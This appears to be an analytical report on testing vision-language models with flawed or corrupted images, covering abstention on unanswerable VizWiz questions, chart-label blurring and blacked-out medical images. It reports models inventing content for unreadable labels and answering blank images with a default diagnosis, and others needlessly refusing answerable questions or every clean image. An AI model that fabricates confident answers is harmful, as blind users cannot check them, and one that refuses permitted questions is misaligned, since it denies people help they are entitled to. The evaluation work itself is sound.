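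A more serious doubt concerns the labels, because the researchers could look products up online while the models had only the photograph. One badly framed picture shows a blue 12-pack with the word "zero" on it. The correct label is Sprite Zero, but GPT-4.1 answered Dr Pepper and the other three models answered Pepsi. Someone who compares packages online can work out the brand, but it isn't clear that a person with only the photograph could, so some of the answers may be lost by the standard of this kind of test.

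Garg and colleagues do not report how often they searched. If 5% of the flawed photographs had labels that nobody could get from the picture, and GPT-4.1 failed on all of them, its accuracy on the rest would be 78.8%, about 20 points below its score on unflawed photographs. Such labels would have to make up 24% of the labels on flawed photographs to explain the whole drop.

The results show that much of the weaker models' drop in accuracy comes from failing on pictures that still contain the answer. GPT-4.1 identified the product in 846 flawed pictures and Llama in 498, so GPT-4.1 was right and Llama wrong on at least 348. A model is unlikely to guess both a brand and a variety, so the information was almost certainly in those 348 pictures, which make up more than half of Llama's 632 failures. The same reasoning gives at least 438 of Molmo's 722 failures.

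A builder could settle the matter by asking five new people to identify each flawed product without searching the web. The 5,650 judgments would cost about $750 at the price Chiu and colleagues paid.

### Combined flaws and partial answers

The regressions that Garg and colleagues ran on these results report changes in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, which are easy to misread as changes in accuracy. Blur lowered GPT-4.1's odds by 93.8%, but because its odds on unflawed photographs were about 61 to 1, its fitted accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 79.0%.

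Combined flaws reduced accuracy less than these odds would suggest. If blur and bad framing each lowered the odds as much together as they did alone, GPT-4.1 would have identified 24% of products in photographs with both flaws, but it identified 71%. The researchers suspect that once a photograph is bad enough, degrading it further makes little difference.

This may be true for Molmo, but GPT-4.1 was still right about most of these pictures. The way the photographs were chosen is probably part of the explanation. Each flawed photograph had at least one flaw that four or five workers had ticked, but a second flaw such as blur needed only two votes to count, so second flaws were probably milder. The researchers had also removed even slightly distorted pictures from the unflawed set, which makes the difference between no flaw and one flaw look larger.

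Small differences in framing could change whether a model answered correctly. None of the four models identified a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a blurred, sideways photograph that cut the "M" in half. Three of them identified it in another blurred, sideways photograph that showed the whole "M". An artificial benchmark that crops pictures in steps of 20% would not test differences this small.

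The accuracy figures don't separate incomplete captions from false ones. Gemini described a blurred can of Great Value light red kidney beans as Dole strawberries in syrup. A caption saying that the variety was unreadable would also have been marked wrong, though it would have done far less harm. A tool misidentified one survey respondent's canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. The prompt also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have made them less likely to say that a label was unreadable.

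All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Newer models can still miss information that is present in an image. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) had models describe charts from scientific papers and scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. Rotating the charts lowered GPT-5.2's score from 91.6 to 70.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 90.2 to 72.0, although rotation removes no information and a person can turn the page. Visual noise made almost no difference. The upright scores cover 250 charts and the rotated scores only 100, but the drop is too large to be explained by the difference in samples.

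### Declining to answer VizWiz questions

When the answer is lost, testers need to know whether the model abstains, not whether it matches the recorded answer. They also need to know how often it abstains without reason, as an early test on VizWiz shows. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected long answers to 600 VizWiz questions from six models and from people experienced in describing images. Crowd workers had labeled 230 of the questions unanswerable. A reply counted as abstaining if it had at least one sentence stating that the model could not answer.

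The researchers report recall $R$ (the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined) and precision $P$ (the share of its refusals that were justified). With 230 unanswerable and 370 answerable questions, these imply a rate of needless abstention of

$$\frac{230}{370} \cdot R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

The last two columns below come from this formula, except for the experts, whose refusals the paper counts directly. "Instructed" means the prompt included an instruction to decline unanswerable questions.

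| | Declined unanswerable questions | The same, instructed | Declined answerable questions | The same, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 26% | 36% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% | 8% | 32% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% | 2% | 17% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% | 2% | 20% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% | 4% | 40% |
| Human experts | 57% | – | 16% | – |

The instruction made every one of these now dated models decline more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. InstructBLIP went from almost never refusing answerable questions to refusing 40% of them. The figures for GPT-4V need some caution, because in a separate breakdown in the paper it admitted failure on 59% of unanswerable and 38% of answerable questions.

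The experts' results cast doubt on the labels. They answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had called unanswerable, and a few crowd workers had often answered these questions as well. The experts also spent almost four minutes on each question. A model that answers one of those 99 questions may be reading the picture well, but it would be scored as failing to abstain. On a corrupted benchmark, such cases can be checked against the clean answer.

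Some replies combine a guess with an abstention. One included a guess, based on color, that the picture "might be a jar of pasta sauce", along with a warning that the text was not completely legible. Huh and colleagues count this as abstaining, though a strict scorer might count it as an answer. For a blind user, such a reply is arguably better than a guess or an abstention alone. A builder who allows these replies should give them a separate category, because otherwise models could earn credit on both groups of questions by adding a warning to every guess.

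People who cannot see a picture have little way to tell when a confident answer is wrong. Blind and low-vision participants rated the long answers' likelihood of being correct at 0.84 out of 1 on average. They trusted Gemini's short answers partly because answers from GPT-4V and the experts expressed doubt more often. A model whose answers express doubt can therefore seem less reliable than one that makes up an answer.

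### Knowing that a question is unanswerable and answering it anyway

A test that tells a model to watch for unanswerable questions differs from ordinary use, since most users give no such warning. In He and Chen's tests, closed models recognized 94.9% of unanswerable questions when asked to judge whether they could be answered, but declined only 16.3% when given just the picture and the question. For models with public weights, the corresponding figures were 78.0% and 11.4%.

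| | Unanswerable questions declined, plain question | Judged unanswerable when asked | Answerable questions rejected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

Claude-Haiku-4.5 had the best score for spotting unanswerable questions, but it also rejected most of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini was much better at telling the two apart, yet it declined the fewest questions when the prompt didn't ask it to judge answerability. A test that uses only one kind of prompt would therefore give a misleading ranking of these models.

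Models were worst at declining unanswerable questions about counting. No untrained model declined more than 13% of them, perhaps because a number always looks like a reasonable reply. Gemini-3.8-Flash declined nearly half of the unanswerable questions about text and symbols, but there were only 21 such questions.

The models' internal states do seem to reflect that something is missing. He and Chen computed a single answerability score from measurements taken inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B just before it answered. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one scored higher about 90% of the time. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for producing an answer, so the information has little effect on the reply.

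They then trained the same model to decide whether to answer before replying. The training set included 1,703 VizWiz questions that at least seven of ten workers had called unanswerable, a stricter threshold than the usual half. The trained model declined 86% of the unanswerable questions and needlessly declined 13% of the answerable ones. The improvement carried over only weakly to Guo and colleagues' altered questions and images, where the model made the right decision 55.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% before training. A model that has learned to abstain when an object is too small may not do so when the object is blurred or blacked out.

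A refusal also does not show that the model has identified the problem. One existing method inserted a stock refusal whenever it predicted that a question was unanswerable. With the 3B model, it chose correctly between answering and declining for 81% of questions, but gave either a correct answer or a correct account of the missing evidence for only 26%. On a corrupted benchmark, if blur hides the answer in a photo of a carton, the model should identify the blur as the problem. Telling the user to photograph the other side of the carton would be bad advice.

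### Blurring one label and blacking out the image

Oamen and colleagues come closer to a corrupted benchmark by blurring single labels or values in their charts. Software proposed the targets, and human reviewers confirmed them. Some targets could not be worked out from the rest of the chart, so the model should have admitted that it could not read them. In other cases the answer survived the loss of the text that stated it, such as when a blurred value could be estimated from the axis, and the model should have inferred it.

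GPT-5.2 invented content for 96% of the targets that could not be recovered. In one chart, the blurred label had been "Academic Funding", and the model replied "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of such cases, though the two models described clean charts almost equally well. An ordinary accuracy score would hardly distinguish them. GPT-4o judged the replies, so the exact percentages depend partly on its judgment.

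Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, degraded medical images in 14 steps of noise or blur, ending with a completely black image. At each step, the model could choose an option to decline. They tried three models, but only MedGemma gave enough correct and confident answers on clean images to study. Another model, Ovis, declined to answer for all 2,930 clean photographs of eyes, so it would be useless despite getting a perfect score for abstaining on lost answers.

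For MedGemma, the researchers located the severity at which confident correct answers became no more common than always choosing the most frequent class would produce. They then counted how often the model still chose a diagnosis or a yes-or-no answer:

| Images | Cases | Still answered, noise | Still answered, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 256 | 64.8% | 16.0% |
| Skin lesions | 346 | 100% | 100% |
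| Radiology, yes-or-no questions | 128 | 84.4% | 86.7% |

These rates don't measure how often answers were unjustified, because the limit comes from the model's behavior, as in Liu and colleagues' automatic labels, and not from what a clinician could still see. At the limit for noise, MedGemma still gave the correct answer in 67.2% of the radiology cases, and some of those answers may have been well founded.

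A black image can be labeled unanswerable without annotators, because it shows nothing. When black images replaced the originals, MedGemma declined to answer for all 256 eye photographs. It answered "actinic keratosis" for all 346 skin lesions. That was the recorded diagnosis for 64 of them, so the usual scoring would give the model 18.5%. In radiology, it answered "no" 81 times and "yes" 32 times, and declined to answer 15 times.

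These "correct" answers can look like robustness. In 37 of the 128 radiology cases, MedGemma stayed right throughout the noise series and was still right on the fully black image, and the recorded answer was "no" in 34 of them. In 42 others, it lost the correct answer and later recovered it. Excluding the black image leaves only two of these recoveries, so nearly all of them occurred because the model's default reply happened to match the recorded answer.

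MedGemma's perfect record on eye photographs was also fragile, because it depended on where the option to decline appeared. That option was last on the list, and when Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or middle, MedGemma stopped declining blacked-out eye images altogether. Typed replies avoid this problem, but a builder who needs multiple choice should test several option orders.

### Three rates for each model

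For each corruption and severity level, a benchmark should report accuracy and needless abstention on questions whose answers survive, and abstention on questions whose answers are lost. It should also report accuracy and abstention on the clean images for the surviving questions. Without this comparison, a model that abstains on everything, as Ovis did with the eye photographs, would seem to abstain only when the image gets worse.

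Two imaginary models show how much the usual score can hide. Out of 1,000 questions, the answers to 700 survive and 300 are lost.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving answers, correct | 455 (65%) | 455 (65%) |
| Surviving answers, wrong | 175 (25%) | 70 (10%) |
| Surviving answers, abstained | 70 (10%) | 175 (25%) |
| Lost answers, matched the recorded answer | 45 (15%) | 15 (5%) |
| Lost answers, wrong | 240 (80%) | 30 (10%) |
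| Lost answers, abstained | 15 (5%) | 255 (85%) |
| Usual accuracy | 50% | 47% |

X beats Y by three points on the usual score. Both models read the surviving answers equally well, but X gives 415 wrong answers and Y gives 100. However, Y declines a quarter of the questions it could have tried, which would be a nuisance to someone sorting cans.

Averaging the rates into one figure again hides how a model does on each kind of question. The closed models He and Chen tested chose correctly between answering and declining 57.2% of the time on plain questions, but a model that never declined would have scored 50%, since half the questions were answerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions separately and finds that no system it tested, whether a single model or a group of cooperating agents, exceeded 65% on both.

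A builder who needs a single score should state how bad a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, model X scores $500 - 415c$ and Y scores $470 - 100c$, so Y scores higher once $c$ exceeds about 0.1. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is greater than $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% when $c = 1$ and 90% when $c = 9$. The 90% threshold seems closer to what a person with a food allergy would want, while 50% may be enough for the color of a shirt.

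X's 45 matches on lost answers should count toward its score only after a further check, such as comparing its accuracy on those questions with the corrupted image and with no image. If the two rates are similar, the matches are probably guesses. If accuracy is clearly higher with the corrupted image, the model may be recovering something that people cannot see, which deserves separate mention.

Testers should also report the rates for both the plain question and a version that permits the model to decline. The first shows what a user would get without special instructions, and the second shows whether a simple change to the prompt would help. The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model, as the gap between 16.3% and 94.9% suggests.

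Mild corruptions cause few answers to be lost, which leaves few questions on which to measure abstention. If 5% of answers are lost in a set of 200 questions, there are only ten such questions, and an abstention rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 31 points either way. Pooling lost answers across severity levels of the same corruption makes sense, though repeated copies of one picture add less information than new pictures. At high severity, too few answers may survive to compare models' accuracy on them.
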